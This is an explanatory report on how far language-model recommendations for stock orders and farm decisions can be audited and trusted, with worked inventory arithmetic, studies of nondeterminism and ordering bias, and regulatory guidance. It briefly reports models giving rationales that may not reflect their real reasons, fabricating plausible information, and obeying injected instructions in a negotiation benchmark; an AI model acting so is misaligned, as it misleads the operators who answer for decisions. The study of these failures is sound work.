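# Language-model recommendations in operational decisions: how far they can be explained and whether users trust them appropriately

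## How language models advise on operational decisions

Operational decisions are the recurring choices that keep a business or a farm running, such as how much stock to order, when to irrigate or fertilise, and how to reroute shipments when a factory closes. Firms have long made many of these decisions with a solver, conventional software that computes a decision from an explicit objective and constraints. More recently, people have begun asking the same questions of large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train an LLM on text, and it produces an answer piece by piece, usually with some randomness. The operator is the person who must act on the answer and is responsible for the outcome, for example a planner, dispatcher, farmer or agronomist.

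*Beyond the model* (Kpodo, 2026) reports that farm advisory services increasingly offer growers LLM chatbots that advise on matters from pests to commodity prices. Microsoft has connected an LLM to the software that plans server deliveries for its data centres. These products differ a good deal, but each gives the operator an answer in ordinary prose, often with reasons.

### One order, worked through

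A planner manages the stock of one product. Customers want an average of 100 units a week, with a standard deviation of 20, so demand falls between 80 and 120 in about two weeks out of three. The planner orders every week, and each order takes three weeks to arrive. Next week's order will arrive four weeks from now, so the stock on the shelf and on the way, including today's order, must last until then.

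Average demand over four weeks is 400. If weeks are independent, good and bad weeks partly cancel out, so the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of weeks. Over four weeks it doubles to 40 rather than quadrupling to 80.

Each unit sold earns a margin of 4. Each unit left over at the end of a week costs 1 to hold. Running short is thus dearer than running over, and the planner should stock more than the average. To see how much more, take one extra unit. If demand turns out high enough to need it, it earns 4; if not, it costs 1. Extra units pay for themselves until the chance that the last one stays on the shelf reaches 4/(4+1), or 0.8. Operations researchers call this ratio the critical fractile. On a bell curve, a stock level that covers demand with a probability of 0.8 lies 0.84 standard deviations above the average, so the target is

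400 + 0.84 × 40 ≈ 434 units.

This target is the base-stock level, and the 34 units above the average are safety stock. Under the base-stock rule, the order is the base-stock level minus the inventory position (units on hand or in transit). If that position is 300 units, the order is 134.

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this rule as its conventional baseline, with a cap on the size of any one order that would reduce 134 to 133 here. The rule is exactly optimal only if deliveries arrive immediately and demand follows a bell curve. When deliveries take time and customers leave if an item is out of stock, an exact solution is impractical to compute, and the rule is a good approximation. It also weights all past demand equally, assumes the promised delivery time is correct, and doesn't account for promotions.

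Suppose the planner now gives an LLM the same figures, the rule's answer of 134, a note from the sales team about a promotion, and an email from the supplier warning of a delay. The model recommends 180 and gives a tidy paragraph that mentions both the promotion and the delay.

An order of 180 might be sensible. If the promotion adds 46 units to demand over the four weeks and the delivery comes on time, the rule would order 180 once someone corrected the forecast. With no extra demand from the promotion, the rule would order about 186 if the delivery were half a week late and 238 if it were a full week late. So 180 could be an exact allowance for the promotion that ignores the delay, a partial allowance for the delay that ignores the promotion, or some blend of the two. It could also be a round-looking number somewhat above 134. The paragraph that came with the recommendation would read much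 the same in every case.

### From prompt to recommendation

A prompt is the text that a user or program gives to an LLM. Software first splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into numbers. These numbers pass through many layers of arithmetic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that models of this type learn from data instead of following written instructions. When the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its units. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025), which explains LLMs to supply chain managers, describes the basic training task as predicting the next word.

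When the model is in use, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, typically at random but weighted towards the likelier ones, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token. A two-paragraph recommendation takes a few hundred such picks.

Suppose the text so far ends with "I recommend ordering", and the model gives 180 a probability of 0.5, 150 a probability of 0.3 and 134 a probability of 0.2 (treating each number as one token). With the same prompt, the model will recommend 180 half the time and one of the other numbers the rest of the time, but the planner doesn't see these probabilities. Once 180 is in the text, every later token depends on it. The justification that follows is therefore a likely continuation of a text that recommends 180, and the model would have justified 150 if that number had been drawn.

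Many newer models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits this technique with marked gains in mathematics, coding and science. The recommended number now comes after the working, but the model produces the trace by the same succession of draws, so its answers can still vary between runs. When Baek and colleagues measured how an LLM performed without human help on three test cases, they ran it 100 times on each to average out this variation. The ordering rule needed only one run because it gives the same answer every time.

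In a serious application the prompt is long. Baek and colleagues' prompt sets out the rules of the inventory problem, the formula behind the conventional recommendation, the formula's known weaknesses, and a four-step checklist that ends with a justification of the chosen quantity. Each period, the program adds the current stock, the orders in transit, the demand history and the formula's recommendation. The model returns an order quantity, a full rationale and a summary of one to three sentences for a human reader. Each call starts with no memory of earlier ones, except for a short memo in which the model can record information for the next period, such as a lasting change in demand.

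A farmer using a chatbot works with much less structure and may not know everything that went into the answer. Precision Farming Dealer's *Artificial intelligence and data scraping* describes how its author, who works in precision agriculture, asked ChatGPT about creating a custom seeding-rate prescription, a plan that varies how densely the planter sows across a cornfield. The reply opened with "Perfect" and promised a practical step-by-step guide. The author pointed out that the chatbot already had earlier conversations to draw on, so the typed question was only part of the input, and then checked the guide against published research. Generating text token by token does not make the prose less fluent when the advice is poor, and a grower without the author's background would have had no easy way to check the same confident guide.

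### Who sets the number

How much any of this matters depends on what the LLM does in the larger system.

An LLM can make the decision by itself, though its independence is often a matter of degree. *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* (University of Nebraska–Lincoln, 2026) describes a trial in which researchers tested ChatGPT-4o alongside experienced producers in the university's farm management contest. The researchers supplied soil reports, weather and soil-water readings and records of past decisions, and the model generated choices on seed, irrigation, fertiliser and chemicals, with people still involved in the process. Yields were above average, though Walters (2026), in a summary for growers also titled *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?*, adds that human expertise still made the difference in profitability. *AI Supports Smarter Crop Management* (2026) reports that a Nebraska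 researcher won a category of the same contest in 2025 using AI, and presents the result as a case of AI combined with human knowledge. Baek and colleagues tested a more independent form, in which the LLM sets every order and never sees the rule's suggestion.

An LLM can instead start from a solver's answer and adjust it. The planner's 180 is an example, with the base-stock rule as a very small solver. Baek and colleagues give two more examples, which show the benefit and the risk of this approach. In one, the rule recommended ordering no more of a strap top because it counted 936 units as on hand or on the way. The LLM treated several long-overdue shipments as lost, cut the figure to 390 and ordered 210 units. The overdue shipments were a sound reason to depart from the rule, but the quoted rationale gives a shortfall of about 300 units, and it is not obvious how 300 became 210.

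The other example used artificial demand drawn from a fixed distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 25. In one period demand was 145, which is high but within the ordinary range. The LLM treated this as a shift to a new level of 130 or more and forecast 145 to 150 for the next period. Demand over the next five periods was 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63. A planner who read the rationales from both examples without knowing the later demand would have found specific figures and a coherent story in each.

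An LLM can also leave the decision to the solver and only put the result into words. Microsoft's cloud business largely works this way. A solver decides which supplier's hardware will meet each request for capacity, when it will ship and where in the data centre it will stand. The solver recomputes the plan every hour, according to *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (Li, Mellou and colleagues, 2023). A planner can ask what it would cost to install some servers a week earlier. The LLM turns the question into a small change to the solver's mathematical model, the solver computes a modified plan, and the LLM reports the difference in a sentence. Simchi-Levi and colleagues put the deployed system's accuracy at around 90 per cent, so the translation can go wrong even when the calculation is sound. But the figures come from a calculation that someone can repeat. In the ordering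 example, the planner would get 134 with an explanation, and could get 180 only if somebody entered the promotion or the delay as a figure.

There are mixed designs as well, such as one in which the LLM estimates demand and the rule computes the order.

### Why the stakes are high

Advice is high-stakes when a mistake causes irreversible losses, there is little time to check the advice, the results come late and depend partly on chance, and a particular person has to answer for them. Stock orders and crop decisions often meet all four conditions.

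In the ordering example, if the planner orders only 134 units and customers would have bought all 46 of the extra units, the firm permanently loses those sales and 184 in margin. If nobody wants the extra units, holding them in the warehouse costs 46 a week. That is a modest sum for one product, but the same choice recurs every week and across a whole range of products. A farmer has fewer chances to recover from a mistake. He cannot get back fertiliser that heavy rain has washed off a field, or undo the delay when a pest treatment comes too late.

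Planners have little time to investigate before they must decide. Simchi-Levi and colleagues give the example of a winter storm that closes a plant for seven days. Before Microsoft introduced its LLM tool, a planner could spend days going back and forth with engineers to understand one of the solver's decisions, and by then the closure would be nearly over.

Feedback on these decisions is slow and hard to interpret. The order in the example takes three weeks to arrive, and by then the planner has placed several more. By design, the rule's target of 434 falls short of four-week demand about one time in five, even when nothing unusual happens. An empty shelf after an order of 134 is therefore weak evidence against the rule, and an order of 180 that sells out is weak evidence for the model. In the test problems of Baek and colleagues, some shipments never arrive, and the decision-maker has to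 infer the loss from the missing delivery. On farms, weather, markets and biological risks add uncertainty, as the University of Nebraska–Lincoln article notes, and a field of corn gives only one harvest a year to learn from.

Responsibility stays with the operator. At Microsoft, planners confirm that a plan meets business needs and ensure that it is carried out, but Simchi-Levi and colleagues note that these planners are not necessarily experts in optimisation. Operators therefore often know the business well but know little about how the recommendation was produced. Better models help, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current techniques do not reduce failure rates to the level many high-stakes settings require. Operators will therefore receive some wrong advice that looks no different from the rest.

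The planner with 134 from the rule and 180 from the model therefore faces two problems. The first is whether anyone can establish why the model's answer was 180, and the second is whether the planner will accept 180 when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Solving one does not solve the other. A firm might show from long records that the model's orders do well without anyone knowing how it arrives at them, and a planner might find an explanation convincing and place a bad order because of it.

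## What an audit needs and why a language model does not supply it

A firm that wants to know why the model recommended 180 could ask how the developer built the system, how the system turns inputs into numbers, why it gave this number, or what records exist to check the answers. Writers on AI have a term for each of these questions, but they don't all define the terms the same way.

Transparency is openness about the system as a whole: who built it, from what data, and how it runs. A system is interpretable if a person can follow its mechanism from input to output and predict how the output will change if an input changes. A single answer is explainable if a user can get an understandable account of why the system gave it. It is auditable if someone who was not involved can check afterwards, from evidence, how it came about. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence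 in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the cybersecurity agencies CISA (United States) and ASD's ACSC (Australia) with seven other government bodies, separates transparency from explainability in much the same way.

The planner's base-stock rule has all four qualities. Its answer follows from five numbers: average weekly demand, the standard deviation, the number of weeks to cover, the critical fractile and the inventory position. An auditor with a calculator can reproduce it years later. The only complete calculation of the language model's answer, 180, is the one the model itself ran. It has billions of steps, none of them labelled with a term such as "promotion" or "delay".

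A system can have some of these qualities without the others. Some developers publish their models' weights, which makes the models more transparent, but nobody can work out an ordering policy from those billions of numbers. The paragraph that came with the 180 is an explanation of a sort that the planner can understand, but it is not evidence of how the model arrived at that number. An audit doesn't require a system simple enough to follow in one's head. A large solver may handle a hundred thousand variables, too many for anyone to follow, but an auditor can still rerun it and check that the plan meets every constraint.

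### The requirements of a process audit

A process audit checks the inputs, rules and steps that produced a recommendation. An outcome audit compares recommendations with known right answers or later results, regardless of how the system reached them. The base-stock rule supplies everything a process audit needs.

| What the auditor needs | What it is for | In the order of 134 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded inputs | To start from the same information | The five numbers |
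| A repeatable result | To confirm that these inputs give this answer | The formula returns 134 every time |
| A stated objective | To judge the answer against what the firm wanted | A margin of 4 against a holding cost of 1, hence 0.8 |
| A link from each input to the answer | To find the input behind a mistake | One more unit of average weekly demand adds four to the order; one more unit in stock removes one |
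| A fixed version | To know that the procedure under examination is the one the firm used | The formula changes only if somebody rewrites it |

Recorded inputs are the easiest of these requirements to meet with an LLM, provided the firm writes the prompt itself, because it then has the sales note, the supplier's email and every instruction on file. The user of a consumer chatbot lacks a complete record, because the provider adds instructions that the user can't see and may add earlier conversations, as in the example of the ChatGPT seeding guide.

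### Running the same prompt twice

If an auditor had the complete prompt and ran it again, about half of all reruns would produce a different order, given the probabilities in the earlier example. A rerun that returns 150 therefore does not show that anyone falsified the record, and one that returns 180 is only weak evidence that the record is accurate.

The usual way to make a model's output repeatable is to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding). The same prompt should then always give the same text, but in practice it often doesn't. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that LLMs recommend, cites tests in which Renze and Guven traced the remaining variation to floating-point arithmetic, batching and hardware.

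Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the result. A machine that keeps four digits rounds 1000 + 0.4 to 1000, and does the same when it adds another 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1000.8, which rounds to 1001. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The resulting small differences can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied, but not when one leads by 0.5 to 0.3. A long answer contains hundreds of these choices, some of them close, and once one token differs, everything after it may differ too.

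How often repeated runs differ depends on what counts as a difference. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) counted any change in the text. Over exact repeats at temperature zero, the share of distinct outputs was about 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B. Many of those differences would not matter to a planner, since the average similarity between outputs was 0.89 and 0.97, respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1.

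*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) used a stricter measure on school-level maths problems, counting only results that flipped between right and wrong. The researchers ran four models twice with identical greedy settings on 902 questions in 6,596 wordings, and between 1.2 and 2.3 per cent of the results flipped. Qwen-3 8B flipped on 2.2 per cent with its reasoning mode off and 1.7 per cent with it on, so writing out the steps did not eliminate the flips.

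The flips went about equally in both directions, and overall accuracy barely moved. A stable average can therefore hide changes in individual answers. *MemCode* (2026), which tests a memory system for AI agents, reports six runs at temperature zero whose scores stayed within 0.84 percentage points of each other, or 13 questions out of 1,540. That is reassuring for a manager interested in average performance but less useful to an auditor asking about one order on one day, because the totals do not show how many answers changed between runs.

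Two tests come closer to advisory work. *Can large language models assist choice modelling?* (2025) tested how well LLMs propose choice models, statistical models that predict which of several options people will pick. Each LLM received the same prompt five times under fixed settings. The proposals differed in how well they fitted the data, although the ranking of the LLMs stayed broadly the same. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested LLM agents that bargain on a person's behalf. Across three runs with different random seeds, two models' overall success rates hardly changed, but one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, complied with injected instructions 57, 46 and 47 per cent of the time.

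None of these tests involved stock orders, and most used small or older models, so the percentages do not apply to the best current systems. But part of the cause is how servers do arithmetic, which a better model on the same kind of server would not change.

### Saying the same thing differently

Rewording a prompt tends to change the answer more than rerunning it does. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models*, small changes to the prompt raised the share of distinct outputs at temperature zero from 0.24 to 0.57 for GPT-4o-mini, and from 0.09 to 0.27 for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of this variation is harmless, since a slightly different question can reasonably get a slightly different reply. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) is more worrying for a planner because it concerns the recommendations themselves. In a deployed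 commercial system, they varied much more when a request was paraphrased than when it was repeated. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the example of two equivalent questions about interview preparation, which can lead a model to recommend different topics even when it has the same evidence.

In the ordering example, the sales team might write "promotion starts Monday, expect a lift" or "we expect higher demand from Monday because of the promotion", with the same business facts behind both. If the first note leads to an order of 180 and the second to an order of 150, the firm's stock depends on how the writer phrased the note. The rule avoids this because somebody has to turn the promotion into a number before the rule can use it.

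Engineering can reduce both problems. A firm that hosts its own model can hold the hardware, software and batching constant, and it can make staff enter facts in a standard form. It can also run the prompt a hundred times and count how often each answer appears. This is similar to the approach in *The Dice Roll Method*, which treats a single query as too little evidence for an audit. The firm might learn that the model returns 180 in 52 runs out of 100, but it would still not know why.

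### An objective nobody wrote down

The rule that produced the 134 is designed to maximize expected profit, given the firm's margin and holding cost. The prompt may contain both figures, but nothing ensures that the model uses them. An LLM is trained on text and later adjusted using human feedback, and neither step optimizes for this firm's profit on this product.

An auditor would want to know the objective because the same order can be right under one and wrong under another. Suppose the model left the forecast alone. An order of 180 brings the inventory position to 480, which is 80 units, or two standard deviations, above average four-week demand. That covers demand about 97.7 per cent of the time. With a holding cost of 1, the margin *m* that would justify such a high level satisfies

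*m*/(*m* + 1) = 0.977, so *m* ≈ 43.

An order of 180 would therefore suit a firm that loses 43 on every missed sale, but this firm loses only 4. It would also suit this firm if the promotion added 46 units to demand. An auditor cannot tell from the number alone whether it reflects a higher forecast or a heavier penalty for running out. The difference matters because a higher forecast calls for a check of the sales team's figures, while a heavier penalty means that the model is solving the wrong problem.

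### Inputs with no fixed effect

Anyone can work out how each input to the rule affects the order. For example, if the standard deviation were 25 instead of 20, the order would rise by about 8 units. The LLM receives the promotion and the delay as sentences in its prompt. Those sentences changed the probabilities of the tokens that became "180", but the calculation need not include a step where the promotion accounted for 46 units or any other definite amount.

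The auditor could delete the supplier's email and run the prompt again. If the answer fell by 30 units to 150, the difference might be the allowance for the delay, but it might also come from the change in wording or from chance. Better methods exist for tracing an answer to its inputs, but they need careful interpretation too.

### A moving target

The auditor also has to know which model produced the 180. The provider of a hosted model can change its weights, its hidden instructions or the software that runs it while keeping the product's name, and providers eventually withdraw old versions. A rerun in March may therefore be no evidence about an order from October. Publishing the weights doesn't entirely solve this. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* had to leave Llama 3.1 8B, a model with public weights, out of its rerun comparison because the model's original answers came from a different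 version of the inference software.

A reasoning trace is a dated record of intermediate steps, but it may not fill the gap because several commercial providers show customers only a summary of it. Steps that mattered may therefore be missing from what the auditor reads. The full trace would be better evidence, though even that may not contain the model's real reasons.

### Does a failed audit rule the model out?

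These failures suggest an argument against using LLMs for serious operational decisions at all:

1. Responsible use of advice in a high-stakes decision requires that someone can audit it.
2. An audit requires the reasons that produced the advice.
3. An LLM's reasons are unavailable.
4. Therefore operators should not use LLMs for high-stakes decisions.

The second premise is the weakest. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and regulators still approve drugs mainly on the results of trials. Firms often audit experienced staff by their outcomes too. A veteran buyer who orders 180 because "it feels like one of those months" will keep her job if she rarely runs out of stock or fills the warehouse, even if her manager never learns her reasons.

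An audit needs either the reasons for a recommendation or a good enough record of results, and a record is good enough only if it covers the same version of the model and similar decisions. A defender of the argument that an audit must have the reasons can reply that comparing an LLM to a drug or a human buyer is too favourable to the LLM. A drug remains the same compound after its trial, whereas a hosted model may change a month after the firm tested it. Drug trials also collect results from many patients, while a farmer gets one harvest a year. The buyer can answer follow-up questions, remembers last year's promotion and suffers if she gets it wrong. These differences are real, but most of them concern whether good evidence about outcomes exists, and they don't show that an audit must have the reasons.

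The third premise is too strong. With an open model, every weight and intermediate number is available, but there is no reliable translation of them into reasons that a planner would recognise. Researchers can supply parts of that translation. A firm can also avoid the problem by letting a solver compute the order, because the reasons for the number are then in the solver.

The first premise is reasonable, but how thorough the audit must be depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A firm might accept weak evidence when the risk is a few dozen unwanted units, but it would need stronger evidence when the risk is fertiliser being washed away.

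An operator should not act on a recommendation without checking it by some other means if a mistake would be irreversible and the operator has neither the reasons for the recommendation nor a relevant record of results. This rules out some uses of LLMs, and it would also rule out relying on a human adviser who gave no reasons and had no relevant record.

### Guidance for operators of physical systems

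The December 2025 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC covers operational technology, meaning systems that control physical processes, such as dams, water treatment works and traffic signals. Stock ordering is mostly outside its scope. The agencies note that LLMs typically run in a company's business software, where they may use data exported from the control network.

They list a lack of explainability among the risks, since it makes it hard to diagnose errors or audit a system properly and can lengthen recovery after a failure. They also warn that a robust audit trail of AI-driven decisions may be hard to produce, even where regulations require one. They add that operators who rely too heavily on AI may overlook safety-critical information that the AI has missed, and may lose the skills to run equipment without AI.

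The strongest statement is that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. It appears under reliability, next to a warning that AI can fabricate plausible but false information, so it does not depend on the argument about missing reasons. Even an LLM that documented its reasoning perfectly would be unfit for safety decisions if it sometimes invented a pressure reading.

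One of the agencies' recommendations fits poorly with the others. To help people validate AI outputs, they tell operators to request that the outputs include clear documentation of the decision-making process. An LLM will readily produce this. In the ordering example, it would write a longer version of the paragraph about the promotion and the delay, formatted as a procedure. The documentation helps only if it is true, and an untrue version could make a bad order look as though someone had checked it. The agencies seem aware of this problem. They write elsewhere in the guidance that LLMs often operate opaquely, and they call it an open question whether explainability tools would be adequate for operational technology.

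Their other recommendations, all voluntary, don't require the AI to explain its outputs. They advise firms to log timestamps, inputs and outputs, to train staff to check AI outputs against separate sensors or their own senses, and to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional control. They also suggest contracts under which vendors give details of the AI in their products, and they want vendors to disclose any sign that it can give improper advice.

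### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has legal force, but its heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) describe two routes into that category. The first covers AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one under the product laws listed in Annex I, but only if the product needs a third-party safety assessment. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

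Annex III does not list stock ordering, route planning or crop advice. Dispatch software could still qualify as high-risk under the employment entry, which includes systems that allocate tasks according to a worker's behaviour or personal traits. The legal newsletter datalawgy reports in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that the Commission does not regard yield forecasting as a safety component. The Commission would presumably treat a chatbot that recommends a fertiliser rate the same way, however much a mistake might cost the farmer.

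Annex III overlaps with operational decisions mainly in infrastructure. It includes safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. On its page *Critical Infrastructure*, the Commission counts as high-risk a system that adjusts traffic lights and one that detects anomalies in electricity-grid data to support decisions about load, stability or shutdown. It excludes an assistant that predicts energy consumption and gives recommendations. It also excludes a tool that detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check, because it considers that the tool merely enriches the operator's decision. The difference between the two anomaly detectors is very small, and the exemption makes most sense if operators actually check the tool's output.

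In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which narrowed what counts as a safety function. A system has one only if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, which excludes systems meant solely to assist users or optimise performance. Most planning tools can be described as assistance or optimisation. However, a component can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. The amendment also moved machinery, which would include many farm robots, to a part of Annex I where most of the Act's duties do not apply directly. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

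The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An exempt tool built on an LLM could therefore become subject to the duties when its underlying model is replaced, if the replacement counts as a significant change.

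Once the duties apply, Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify when the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, and must support monitoring of the system in use. For an LLM, a good log could supply the inputs and version number that a process audit needs, but Article 12 does not require the log to show why the system gave a particular answer.

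Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on that output, override it and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

A record of the system may leave out what those people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are not enough, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. If the planner's 180 turned out badly, an ordinary system log would record the prompt and the answer, but not whether she compared 180 with the rule's 134, phoned the supplier about the delay, or simply clicked "accept".

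## Checking recommendations by their results

The firm can find out how often the model's recommendations turn out well, even if nobody can reconstruct why it recommended 180. This kind of outcome audit requires a way to tell good recommendations from bad ones, enough cases for luck to average out, and future decisions that resemble the tested ones and use the same version of the model.

A firm can check stock-ordering recommendations fairly well by their results. Once it knows a month's demand, it can calculate what any order would have earned, including orders it never placed. It can also run hundreds of old decisions through a model and score the answers, provided it recorded both its sales and the customers who couldn't buy what they wanted. Farming recommendations are harder to check because a farmer who irrigates on Tuesday sees the yield that follows but never the yield from waiting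 until Friday.

### A problem with a known best order

In the newsvendor problem, a seller places one order before knowing demand, can't restock, and can't keep leftovers. Suppose each unit sells for 12 francs, leftovers are worthless, and demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 300. If a unit costs 3 francs, the seller forgoes 9 francs on each missed sale and loses 3 on each leftover, so the critical fractile is 9/(9+3) = 0.75 and the best order is about 225. If a unit costs 9 francs, the fractile is 3/12 = 0.25 and the best order is about 75.

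People order too close to the average demand of 150. In an experiment by Schweitzer and Cachon (2000), participants ordered 177 on average when units were cheap and 134 when they were expensive. In *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025), Liu, Chen and Zhong gave the same problem to GPT-4, GPT-4o and the much smaller LLaMA-8B. Each model ordered for 15 rounds, explained each order, and then saw the actual demand and its profit. The researchers repeated every condition 10 times with different demand sequences.

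| | Average order, unit cost 3 | Average order, unit cost 9 | Expected profit per round from that order, unit cost 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 75 | 114 |
| People | 177 | 134 | 46 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 | −84 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 | −61 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 | −22 |

The last column follows from the set-up. The *k*th unit sells only if demand reaches *k*, which has a probability of (301 − *k*)/300. Adding up the expected revenue from an order of *q* units and subtracting the cost gives an expected profit of 3*q* − *q*(*q* − 1)/50. This falls to zero at 151 units, so all three models ordered enough, on average, to lose money.

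Liu and colleagues describe the pattern as an amplified human bias. That fits the size of the errors, since GPT-4 over-ordered by 100 units at the high cost and people by 59. But the models' behaviour also differs in kind, because they hardly responded to the cost. When the cost rises from 3 to 9, the best order falls by 150 units. People cut their orders by 43 units, GPT-4 and GPT-4o cut theirs by only 7, and LLaMA-8B ordered more.

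An audit with badly chosen cases would miss this. The researchers also tested bell-curve demand, for which the best orders were 184 at the low cost and 117 at the high cost. GPT-4 ordered 181 and 176. A firm that tested it only on high-margin products would have found an average error of 3 units and approved it. The planner's product in the running example is of this type, with bell-curve demand and a fractile of 0.8. If the firm then used the model for low-margin products, it would overstock them. The audit has to include cases where ordering somewhat above average is the wrong answer.

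### Other biases, and how models differ

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, tested five models in five simulated supply chains, including a 20-round newsvendor problem. They measured the pull towards average demand with an anchor factor α, defined by

*q* = μ + (1 − α)(*q*\* − μ),

where *q* is the model's order, μ is average demand and *q*\* is the best order. A factor of 0 means the best order, and a factor of 1 means that the model simply orders the average. Above 1, the model has moved away from the best order.

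GPT-4o scored 1 when the task was worded as earning profit and 0.925 when it was worded as avoiding cost. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.375, which would mean ordering about 122 when the average is 150 and the best order is 225. GPT-4.1 scored 0.405, equivalent to an order of about 195 in the same example. The paper is inconsistent about GPT-4.1, listing it in one place among the models that overcame the bias and in another among those with a substantial bias. Only Gemini-2.5-flash-lite showed no anchoring.

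The two studies have conflicting results on demand chasing, which means moving an order towards the previous round's demand. In this problem, that demand carries no information about the next round. Liu and colleagues found that in one condition GPT-4o moved its order towards the latest demand every time after its largest errors, compared with 16.5 per cent of the time for people. Zhao and colleagues, who also tested GPT-4o, found less chasing in LLMs than in humans. The conflict may come partly from how they measured chasing. Liu and colleagues counted the direction of each change, while Zhao and colleagues used the correlation between an order and the previous demand. A model that moved its order 2 per cent of the way towards the latest demand every round would score 100 per cent on direction, but its correlation would be only about 0.2 in the long run.

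Good performance on one ordering problem did not carry over to another. Zhao and colleagues also ran the beer game, in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order from the next firm up the chain. Small changes in customer demand tend to grow into large swings in orders at the factory end, which is called the bullwhip effect. The researchers measured it by dividing the standard deviation of orders at one stage by that at the stage below, so a ratio above 1 means the swings grew. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, the best model on the newsvendor problem, had the worst ratios, 19.2 and 28.6.

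The choice of outcome also matters. In a problem where stock carries over between periods and deliveries arrive at uncertain times, stock ran out in about 25 per cent of periods with GPT-4.1 and 26 per cent with Qwen-2.5-72B. But Qwen's stock was nearly three times as high relative to demand, and its average cost was 649, compared with 332 for GPT-4.1. A manager who tracked only shortages would have missed these differences.

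### Whether better prompts remove the errors

In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the models the critical-fractile formula. They report that GPT-4o's orders then became nearly optimal, while those of GPT-4 and LLaMA-8B did not. GPT-4 sometimes chose a different quantity from the one it had calculated with the formula. In one case it wrote that the formula gave 225 but that it would order 210 to limit the risk of a surplus. This example appears under the high-cost condition, where the formula gives 75, so either the example is in the wrong place or GPT-4 had also misapplied the formula.

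Average orders with the formula are reported only for a version in which demand runs from 901 to 1,200. The best orders are 1,125 at the low cost and 975 at the high cost, and GPT-4o ordered 1,126 and 976. GPT-4 ordered 1,112 and 980, both within about 1.2% of the best order. But the best order at the low cost is only about 75 units above average demand, so GPT-4's shortfall of 13 units was roughly a sixth of the adjustment needed. LLaMA-8B ordered about 1,001 at either cost.

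Liu and colleagues conclude that the biases come from the models' architecture because they persist when the formula is supplied. GPT-4o's results count against this as a general claim. The proposed explanation is that GPT-4 "overthinks" and GPT-4o has a more streamlined design, but this is hard to test from outside because OpenAI has published little about how the two models differ.

Instructions without a formula can help too. When Zhao and colleagues prompted Qwen-2.5 to reflect slowly and deliberately, its anchor factor fell from 0.70 to 0.255. If the best order were 225, that would raise its order from about 172 to 206. In the beer game, Qwen's two bullwhip ratios fell from 13.8 to 4.5 and from 23.1 to 10.7 when each model could see its partners' position. GPT-4o responded to the same information by copying its partners, which removed the swings but also stopped it from trying other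 strategies.

All these models are now old, and a newer one may well solve the newsvendor problem without help. The firm can check whether it does in an afternoon, because the firm can calculate the right answer. It would need to repeat the check whenever the model or the prompt changes.

### One plot in Nebraska

Nobody can calculate the right answer in advance on a farm. In the University of Nebraska–Lincoln trial that began in 2024, the plot run on ChatGPT-4o's advice ranked in the top third for yield. Its yield was statistically higher than the average of the farmer-managed plots, according to the university's article. But the plot used irrigation water less efficiently than average and was not the most profitable.

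A good rank in one contest is weak evidence of skill, since an adviser no better than the rest would finish in the top third about one year in three. The statistical test is stronger evidence, but it compares plots that all had the same summer. It doesn't show how well the advice would work in a drought or on different soil.

The rival teams may also have given up some yield to save water or fertiliser, because the contest's prizes emphasise profitability and efficiency, according to Nebraska Farm Bureau. High yield with poor water efficiency could therefore mean that ChatGPT managed the crop well, or only that it irrigated more than the other teams thought worthwhile. The model lacked data on irrigation costs, real-time weather forecasts and variation within the field, so it was poorly equipped to judge whether another watering would pay for itself.

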